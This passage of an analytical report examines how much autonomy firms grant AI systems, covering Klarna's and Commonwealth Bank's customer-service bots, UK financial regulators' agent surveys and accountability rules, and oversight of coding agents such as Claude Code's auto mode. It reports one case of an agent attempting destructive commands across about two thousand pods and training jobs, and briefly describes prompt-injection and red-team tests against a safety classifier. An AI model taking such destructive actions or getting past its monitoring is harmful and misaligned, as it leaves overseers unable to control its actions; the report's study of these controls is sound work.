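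Executives' predictions deserve particular caution. IMA India reports that all ten organisations expect to move toward more autonomy and less routine review, and concludes that companies give AI more autonomy only when it has earned trust. But it also notes that human review, introduced as a temporary safeguard, is becoming standard practice, and in its logistics case the deciding factor was data. Two customer service systems seem to have changed for still other reasons, including cost and pressure from staff.

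### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" credit, first used AI to help its customer service agents. In February 2024 it launched an assistant that talks to customers and resolves their problems by itself. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying technology, says in *Klarna* that the assistant can manage refunds and returns. In its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents.

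At the height of Klarna's publicity about automation, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told CBS News that outside suppliers, not Klarna, employed those agents (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, 2024). He said that Klarna still needed a little over 2,000 of them, down from about 3,000, and that customers should have the option of speaking to a person.

Klarna appeared to reverse course in May 2025. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* relays a Bloomberg interview in which Siemiatkowski announced a hiring effort so that customers could always reach a person. Outsource Accelerator quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Many headlines called the AI project a failure.

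About a week later, *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reported Siemiatkowski's denial. The assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month and still covered two-thirds of chats. It had also gained tasks, such as telling customers why Klarna had refused them certain services, which it could not do at launch.

Kantrowitz's account fits the published figures better than the headlines did. The figures don't show that Klarna reduced the assistant's authority to make decisions. Klarna changed the staff behind it. The new recruits would work remotely, choosing their own hours, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents. The "return to humans" was therefore largely a plan to replace one group of people with another for the harder conversations that the assistant did not handle.

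How much the assistant contributes is much less certain, because nearly every figure comes from Klarna. The trade publication Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported the company's claims from November 2025. *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026), a slide deck by the consultancy WhiteSight, gives a more recent share of chats but cites no source.

| Date | Share of chats | Reported volume | Equivalent in full-time agents | Reported savings |
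|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Two-thirds | 2.3 million conversations in the first month | 700 | $40 million, forecast for 2024 |
| May 2025 | Two-thirds | 1.3 million errands a month | About 800 | – |
| November 2025 | – | – | 853 | $60 million |
| May 2026 | 80% | – | – | – |

Klarna's figures for volume and staff move in opposite directions. One full-time agent was equivalent to about 3,300 conversations a month in early 2024, and to about 1,600 errands by May 2025. Both figures could be right, since an errand may take several conversations and harder tasks take longer. But Klarna controls how work is converted into a number of "agents", so the rise from 700 to 853 is weak evidence that the assistant does more.

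The savings are also estimates. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside suppliers and what it now expected to spend. The Information later found a savings figure of $39 million for 2024 in Klarna's filing for its stock market listing. That figure is more credible than one in a press release because a misleading securities filing carries legal risk, but it still depends on Klarna's own estimate of what it would otherwise have spent.

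According to Customer Experience Dive (2025), Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 in the two years to early 2025. Total spending on customer service and operations nevertheless rose by 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. Revenue rose by 26% and active users by 32% over the same period, so the assistant may well have saved money as the business grew.

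There is less evidence on quality. Klarna says that customers are as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle nuanced questions. Both accounts can be true because the assistant gets many of the easy questions, so equal satisfaction does not show that it is as skilled as human agents. A fair test would randomly assign similar questions to the assistant and to people.

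Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off service representatives who knew the company well. Siemiatkowski said that suppliers employed the agents and that Klarna's 2022 layoffs included none of them. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* records 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, down from 3,422 a year earlier, but this count excludes outsourced customer service workers, so it can't resolve the disagreement. The report lists those workers as one of two main groups in Klarna's supply chain, and Klarna used an option under European rules to omit full disclosures about such workers.

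In February 2026, Klarna attributed a 49% fall in headcount since 2022 to AI-enabled productivity. Its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave other reasons for part of the fall. Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* describes staff cuts of 39% over two years as a way to reduce losses that he blamed partly on his own overhiring. The company had also stopped recruiting in late 2023 and let its staff shrink as people left.

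By July 2026, CX Today was describing Klarna's approach as a "dual-track" model, with AI handling routine requests and people handling complex or sensitive ones. Klarna goes further with credit decisions, which WhiteSight describes as fully automated and made in seconds. If that is right, one system can refuse a customer credit and another can explain the refusal, with a person involved only if the customer asks for one.

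Klarna's newest assistant, which runs on WhatsApp and iMessage, can also spend a customer's money. It finds products, buys them and handles returns, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release of 17 November. It opened with a waiting list, whereas the service assistant was available in 23 markets within its first month. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users has access.

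### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. The bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot that answers customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. A bank spokesman told Cyber Daily that AI was making it easier and faster for customers to get help, partly by automating simple queries (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025).

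The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

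In August, Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs. The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the *Australian Financial Review*. The bank's statement in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* offered the affected staff a choice of staying in their jobs, moving to another job at the bank or leaving.

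The bank's admissions are the strongest evidence in this case because they went against its interest. But they concern staffing. The bank reversed the redundancies, which is different from reducing what the bot is allowed to do.

Both sides' claims about calls could have been true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises for other reasons, such as a new fee or a fault in the bank's app. But the bank's figure was a poor argument for cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls a week for each job. To fill a 38-hour week, those calls would have had to last more than 50 minutes each, and the bank had said that the bot was for simple queries.

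## Financial services in the United Kingdom

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, have tried to count how many firms give their AI each level of autonomy. They released their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026. Unlike most sponsors of the cross-industry surveys, neither regulator sells AI software or advice. But firms have a reason to sound careful when they answer their own supervisor, so the results may understate how much autonomy they allow.

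DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had detailed questions on agents. In this smaller group, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

### The four steps

The regulators asked which of four kinds of agent each firm had deployed. The last column of the table shows what each kind might do about a bank fee that a customer should not have paid.

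| Step | Share of firms | Approximate number | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 | The agent recommends a refund and an employee decides |
| Execution within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | The agent refunds any first-time fee below £50 |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | The agent chooses the remedy but needs approval for compensation above £200 |
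| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 | The agent looks for wrongly charged customers and refunds them |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms reported more than one step. Both figures are 80%, so every firm with agents seems to use some of them for decision support. DIGIT concludes that most deployments support human decisions, but a count of firms can't show that.

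The second step can involve less human control than the third. An agent that refunds every first-time fee below £50 has little discretion, but it may pay thousands of customers without anyone approving any of the refunds. An agent at the third step has more freedom to choose a remedy, but a person must approve some of its actions. At least 46% of the firms have agents that carry out actions, but the survey results don't show how many of those actions a person sees first.

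The 2% amounts to about two firms. One firm more or fewer would have changed the figure by about a percentage point, so a small change in the next survey would mean very little.

The 80% figure could be too high because firms that use a lot of AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire. If none of the 91 firms that skipped the full version had any agents, the share among all 196 would be 43%. That is an extreme assumption, but the true figure could be well below 80%. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

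### What firms keep from their agents

The most common agents help employees with office work or write code. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to. The share was at most 9% for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even including firms that planned to do so in the coming year. In EY's cross-industry survey, 21% said that their agents could initiate financial transactions. The two surveys differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but financial firms don't appear more willing than others to let agents move money.

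One likely reason is that these actions are hard to undo. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board requested, Mills (2026) expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls for high-value actions and those that matter a lot to a customer. For example, an employee can correct a draft letter before it goes out, but money paid to a fraudster may be gone within minutes.

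Banks can still give agents much of the work that leads up to a decision. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints. Lloyds was piloting a system, with its own employees, to help customers manage their money. The system might one day move savings into tax-free accounts automatically if the customer agreed beforehand, in which case the customer would set the limits rather than a bank employee.

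Customers' attitudes also constrain how much autonomy firms give their AI. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their finances and makes recommendations. The share fell to 30% for AI that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acts alone towards goals they set. The products were hypothetical, and people may change their minds once they have tried one.

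Tasks that firms withhold from AI agents may still be automated by other software. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation with the example of a loan application that software already assesses automatically. Adding AI to that process does not change any employee's role, because no employee was making the decision before. A bank could therefore refuse thousands of loans a day without human review and still truthfully report that no AI agent approves customer outcomes. HSBC India's policy similarly allows full automation for established machine learning but not for generative AI.

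According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide by itself what to buy or sell, although computers have executed trades under fixed instructions for decades.

A firm that makes a trading mistake may not bear all the losses. The same article describes a simulation from the Wharton School, a US business school, in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding repeatedly to each other's moves. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. An employee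 who approves one firm's trades would have trouble spotting the combined effect, because each trade could look sensible on its own.

### Controls before and after launch

In the full survey, 94% of firms reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. Similar shares reported leakage testing and periodic system reviews.

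At least some firms seem to have a demanding review before launch. The Bank of England held discussions with regulated firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) says that cautious risk departments and traditional model validation were slowing the introduction of AI. Traditional validation tests a model at one point in time, which works well for a credit-scoring formula that stays the same until the bank replaces it, but poorly for an agent whose behaviour can change between tests.

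A firm with weak monitoring has a reason to prefer approval gates. A human on the loop can step in only after noticing a problem, which requires a system that tracks errors and raises an alarm. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 letters a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 5%. A firm that samples letters every day could notice within days, while one that reviews the system once a quarter could send about 3,600 extra faulty letters before its next review. For a firm that can't build good monitoring, having an employee approve each letter may be the safest option, although it is slow and the employee may stop reading closely.

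This is only a possible explanation of the survey's results. To test it, the regulators would have to check whether the firms without monitoring are also the ones that rely most on approval, which the published shares don't show. If the explanation is right, better monitoring could lead firms to remove approval gates. In EY's survey, companies with full controls were more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval.

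Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Firms often know little about these third-party systems. The news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that 24% of firms said they understood them in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

A supplier's update can unintentionally bypass a bank's review. Suppose a bank tests a complaints agent in March and a committee approves it. In June, the supplier replaces the underlying model. Because the bank has launched nothing new, it doesn't repeat its launch process, but the agent now applies a looser definition of a "first-time" fee. Employees who approve each refund may notice the difference, but if the agent pays refunds by itself, the bank may find out only when the totals look odd.

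Employee approval of each refund gives limited protection, because a model update may also change the summary that the employee reads. The agent could leave out earlier refunds and make a customer's fourth request look like the first. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring notice of updates, rerunning its tests after each one and letting employees see the original records. An assurance from the supplier cannot replace these checks, because the supplier may never have tested the model on that bank's complaints.

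The FCA has found similar weaknesses in its own work with firms. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from supervision and trials in its AI Lab. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The examples don't show how common poor practice is, but they are consistent with the survey.

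### Two figures of 2%

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) covers AI use cases described by 118 firms. Of those use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The regulators' next survey, two years later, also produced a figure of 2%, but this does not necessarily mean that nothing had changed.

The 2024 figure is a share of use cases, and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. If 100 firms had 50 use cases each and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous, there would be 100 fully autonomous use cases. Each firm could have one, or two firms could have 50 each. The share of firms with a fully autonomous use case could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

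The two surveys also measured different technology. The 2024 question covered all kinds of AI, including the models that banks have long used to spot fraud or score borrowers. The 2026 figure covers only agents, which Mills describes as effectively absent from related surveys two years earlier. An automatic fraud check could have counted toward the 2% in 2024, but would count toward the 2026 figure only if the firm classed it as an agent. "Fully autonomous" is also not quite the same as "limited real-time human involvement", which still allows a person to monitor the system.

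*UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale*, from The Asian Banker, describes the earlier figure as a sign of an emerging shift toward agents. A single figure can't show a change over time, and this one mostly measured things other than agents.

The share of firms using AI is easier to compare across surveys. It rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. UK banks made up 50 of the 118 firms in 2024, so even a modest change in the mix of firms could move the totals. The increase is believable, but it doesn't show that firms are giving AI more autonomy, since a firm can add dozens of AI systems without letting any of them make decisions.

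### Global surveys and the figure of 93%

In April 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, released a much broader survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which covers 628 financial institutions, technology suppliers and regulators in 151 jurisdictions. The law firm Burges Salmon reports in *An eye on AI in financial services* that over half of the financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage.

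According to Burges Salmon, the 21% probably consists mostly of fintechs, technology companies that offer financial services. Their products have regulatory rules, risk thresholds and other limits built in, which makes it easier to trust the products with more autonomy in narrow, repetitive tasks. For example, a lending agent might be unable to approve a loan above a fixed share of the borrower's income.

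If that reading is right, the gap between fintechs and established banks is probably real. Fintechs would have come out ahead even though counting firms with any agent past the pilot stage should favour big banks, which have more places to use one. Established banks may be behind because they have to connect older systems and satisfy the risk departments described at the Bank of England's roundtables. The gap is still uncertain because Burges Salmon is inferring who makes up the 21%, and a fintech that sells an agent has a commercial reason to describe it as advanced.

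The UK survey's 80% is far above Cambridge's 21%, but the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The UK survey came out six months later, and "deployed" can include a bought-in office assistant, which isn't an advanced project. The firms that completed the long UK questionnaire may also be unusually keen on AI.

A third survey seems to conflict much more sharply with the UK results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, reported in *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, 93% of the firms with agents had given them "some level of autonomy". The 93% figure is worldwide, whereas the UK figure is 2%.

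The surveys' figures differ mostly because they used different thresholds for autonomy, from "some level", which is very low, to broad autonomy, which is high. CIO Dive dropped the words "some level" when it cited the alliance's figure alongside the Mills Review, reporting simply that 93% of the firms gave their agents autonomy.

A fairer comparison would use the share of UK firms with agents that let those agents act at all. The published results don't give this share, but they do set limits on it. At least 46% of all firms let agents act, because that many have agents that act within rules. The figure could be as high as 70% if no firm reported more than one of the three higher steps. Since 80% of firms have agents, the share among them is between 58% and 88%. If purely advisory agents also count as having some autonomy, the share rises to 100%. The 93% figure lies between that range and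 100%, which removes most of the conflict.

The remaining difference could come from who answered. The alliance surveyed 340 IT and security professionals around the world between January and March 2026, whereas UK firms were reporting to their regulators. Anjuna, which sells security software for AI, commissioned the survey. The finding most relevant to oversight is that 20% of respondents knew of an AI security incident at their organisation and another 21% weren't sure whether there had been one.

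### The manager who answers for the agent

UK financial firms can't make an AI system responsible for its decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm must assign each key area of its business to a named person, whom the FCA approves. A formal statement sets out that manager's responsibilities. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent the firm from breaking rules in that area, whether an employee, a fixed program or an AI agent makes the decision. Data protection law may impose further limits.

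The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the FCA does not intend to write rules specifically for AI and relies on existing ones, including this regime. A parliamentary committee criticised the regulators' approach in January 2026. Mills agrees with the FCA on the main point, and no firm that contributed to the review argued for changing the accountability model. Firms wanted a clearer explanation of how to comply.

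The Mills review assesses how well the regime works at each of five autonomy levels taken from Feng and colleagues. At levels 1 to 3, where a person still makes the decisions, the regime works well. At level 4, where the AI prepares actions and a person authorises them, the manager is still clearly accountable but has more trouble overseeing the process. At level 5, where the AI acts within limits and a person monitors it, firms may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

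Mills uses level 4 more broadly than Feng and colleagues do. One of the review's level 4 examples is an AI system that investigates suspicious transactions and drafts a report to the authorities, but an analyst must approve the report before it is filed. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that needs consent for every action belongs near the bottom.

The regime gives managers a reason to favour approval gates, even poor ones. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account, the responsible manager can point to a log showing that an employee approved the closure. This looks like a reasonable step even if the employee never read the file.

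The Mills Review warns that human reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI, and that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. It says firms should specify what the person is expected to do, what information they get, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how escalation works. It also says the FCA should expect evidence from live operation, such as monitoring that detects when a system has moved outside its limits. For a high-volume agent, a record of errors found and corrected would be better evidence of control than a long list of approvals.

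Personal accountability probably helps explain why so few UK firms allow broad autonomy. Respondents told Mills that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about adopting autonomous AI, which implies that uncertainty holds some of them back. However, firms tend to ask for clearer guidance whatever they plan to do. The large American institutions that refuse to let AI decide trades also answer mainly to other regulators, although their London businesses come under UK rules. A good test would compare similar firms inside and outside the accountability regime, but the Bank of England and FCA survey has no such comparison group.

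Regulation could also lead firms to give their AI systems more autonomy. If the FCA tells managers exactly which tests, records and alarms count as reasonable steps, some may decide they can safely remove an approval gate. The FCA published its expectations for firms and technology providers in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, about a month after the survey, so the survey can't reflect any change that followed.

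For the FCA's own work, Mills recommends a limit similar to the one most firms have chosen. The regulator's agents could monitor firms and prepare requests for information. They should not reach level 5, and human supervisors would still make the key decisions.

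## Software development with coding agents

Coding agents write and edit programs, and they were among the most common agents in the UK finance survey. A company can have a person check an agent's work at three points, and it may drop one check while keeping the others. Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that leaves postage out of refunds. The agent reads the code, edits it and runs commands on the developer's computer, perhaps to install a component or test the result. The developer could approve each command. A colleague could review the finished change, called a pull request or merge request, before it joins the shop's shared code. The shop could also require a manager to approve the release before the new code starts to handle real refunds.

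| Point of approval | What the person sees | Error the person could stop | Error the person would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command | One instruction to the computer | The agent deletes a folder of customer records | The new formula refunds postage twice |
| The finished change | All the edited code | The new formula refunds postage twice | The agent has already deleted the folder |
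| Release to live systems | Test results and timing | The new code goes live in the middle of a sale | A fault that the tests don't cover |

Reviewing an agent's finished change is a poor substitute for approving its commands, because even a careful reviewer can't bring back a folder that the agent deleted along the way. A company that stops approving commands therefore needs some other protection while the agent runs them, such as the isolated copies of live systems that some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* use.

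### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and the agents that other companies build with its Claude models through an application programming interface (API). The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions. For customers' agents, they saw only separate tool calls, each a single action such as running code or sending a message, and they drew a random sample of 998,481. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

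By default, Claude Code asked for approval of every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops). Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the work and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

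That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone was watching for mistakes. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. An impatient user can stop a slow agent without reading any of its commands. Experienced users also left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the records don't show whether they were satisfied with the work or weren't watching it. The Decoder, a technology news site, drew the less favorable conclusion that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

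The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of experience. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as another possible reason for the extra interruptions.

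The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic argues that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a choice separate from capability.

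The study's only figures for a single company describe Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. The staff may have trusted the agent more, or it may have made fewer mistakes. People who work at the company that makes the agent probably know its weaknesses better than most customers do, so other companies can't assume that they could intervene less as safely.

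### A person "in some way"

Of the tool calls made through the API, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure overstates human oversight in some cases and understates it in others. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, the records leave out anything that happens after the agent finishes, so if a company lets an agent write code all night and an engineer reads the result in the morning, the tool calls may look entirely unsupervised.

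The 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If an agent reads and edits 124 files and then emails a customer each time it does a job, only one of its 125 actions, or 0.8%, is irreversible, but every job includes one. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 actions. Some may have been harmless tests, since the researchers could not tell tests from real use.

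People were less involved in complex work. They appeared to take part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This pattern is almost the reverse of what MIT CISR's matrix recommends for ambiguous decisions. However, complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, and a person may have reviewed the compiler once it was finished.

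The study's data cover users and accounts, not company policy, so a developer who turns on automatic approval might be following the employer's rules, breaking them or working on a hobby project. Two developers on the same team could give the same agent different decision rights, and a survey asking their manager how much autonomy the company allows would miss that difference.

Anthropic argues from its findings that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would benefit from not having such rules, because its agents are more useful when they stop less often. Its evidence in February was also thin, since a record of who approved what can't show whether approval prevents harm.

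### Approval fatigue and a new default

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default no longer ask users to approve each action. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users therefore mainly see the actions that are escalated to them.

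Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to opt in. Anthropic planned to switch their default within about a month, after giving their administrators time to review the change. In an update on 22 October, it still promised to email enterprise administrators before the switch.

Administrators can make auto mode the default for a whole organisation or disable it, so the company decides rather than the individual developer. The health company Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. On the smaller plans, the agent could gain autonomy without anyone at the customer's company deciding that it should. At a small firm whose developers never changed their settings, the agent needed approval for each command on 13 August but no longer needed it in new sessions the next day.

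According to Anthropic, users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone doesn't prove users were careless. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command does, but the figure at least shows that users of the same product will say no when they have something worth reading.

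Many users had already stopped using the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Auto mode adds a check to sessions that would otherwise have had none. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. But users who had chosen to skip checks by default kept that setting unless they agreed to switch.

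### The test with 1,053 people

To compare auto mode's classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

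Anthropic also counted the commands on which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from those counts.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A cautious company might also require human approval for every command that auto mode allows. In this test, adding the testers' review would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who sees only the commands that the classifier lets through would also have very few bad ones to find, which makes it even harder to stay alert.

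Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict low effort throughout, but not this decline, which looks more like habit or tiredness.

Developers at work might behave differently from the testers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a mistake had little consequence for them, and someone guarding an employer's customer database would probably read commands more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop only about 54%. It seems safe to conclude that approving long streams of commands is a weak control, but the exact gap between people and the classifier is much less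 certain.

A more serious omission is the number of safe commands that auto mode blocked, because a useless classifier that blocked everything would still catch every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, but doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

The company's evidence from real work has a different weakness. It covers only sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode is safer overall, because the systems may have flagged a different share of sessions in each. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode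 sessions, perhaps because the latter ran longer, 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions would contain such an action, against 72 in auto mode, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Two further evaluations involved outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built artificial attacks to get past the classifier, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models were resisting nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the auto mode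 result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

Anthropic has an interest in longer uninterrupted runs, which make its agent more valuable and are likely to increase use of its models. It also advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it. But the company published the classifier's failures, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

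Auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's staff. In one example, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units in which software runs on a cluster of computers) and to delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of processors. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a review of the finished code would have come too late.

### Review of the finished change

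Some companies let agents work with great freedom but require human review of the finished work. Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality* quotes a company whose internal platform, AirDev, runs agents that carry out well-defined tasks on their own. A human must still review every change, including those written by agents. The number of merged changes from agents grew from 60 in the platform's first two months to over 3,700 in March 2026.

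At 15 minutes each, 3,700 reviews would take 925 hours a month, or full-time work for six or seven people. The company cites the number of merged changes as proof that its system works, but that number would also rise if reviewers stopped reading the changes. The number of changes reviewers sent back would be better evidence.

Customers of Anthropic describe similar arrangements. Agents at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, work overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished work. These agents would seem almost fully automated to someone who looked only at their commands, because engineers get involved mainly once the changes are finished.

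Reviewing finished changes seems to give people more real authority than approving commands does. Encore (2026), a company that sells software development tools, reports that 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests were accepted, against 84.4% of those that people wrote. If reviewers turned down the other two-thirds of the agents' work, they exercised far more control than the users who rejected 3% of permission prompts. The comparison is rough, because developers probably abandoned some of the unaccepted requests themselves, and Encore compiled its figures from other sources. Encore also reports that AI-generated requests waited 4.6 times as long for a first review, so this kind of control adds delay.

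Encore also reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and that engineers approve it. Approval could mean anything from a close reading to a glance, so the figure shows how common the approval step is at Google but not how carefully engineers check the code.

### Release to live systems

In the summer of 2026, companies seemed most ready to drop the last check. VentureBeat, a technology publication, asked managers and technical staff whether their organisations would let an agent release a change to live systems based on automated tests alone. In July, 75% of organisations that use autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were building toward it within a year. Plumb reports that the share was 56% in August.

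If the samples were random, chance alone would produce a 19-point fall in one month less than 1% of the time, and the true fall would probably lie between 6 and 32 points. These estimates use samples of about 91 people in July and 118 in August. August had 140 respondents, but 16% of them used no autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July results, puts that month's sample at 108. July's 75% is a share of about 91 people if the same proportion used no autonomous agents that month.

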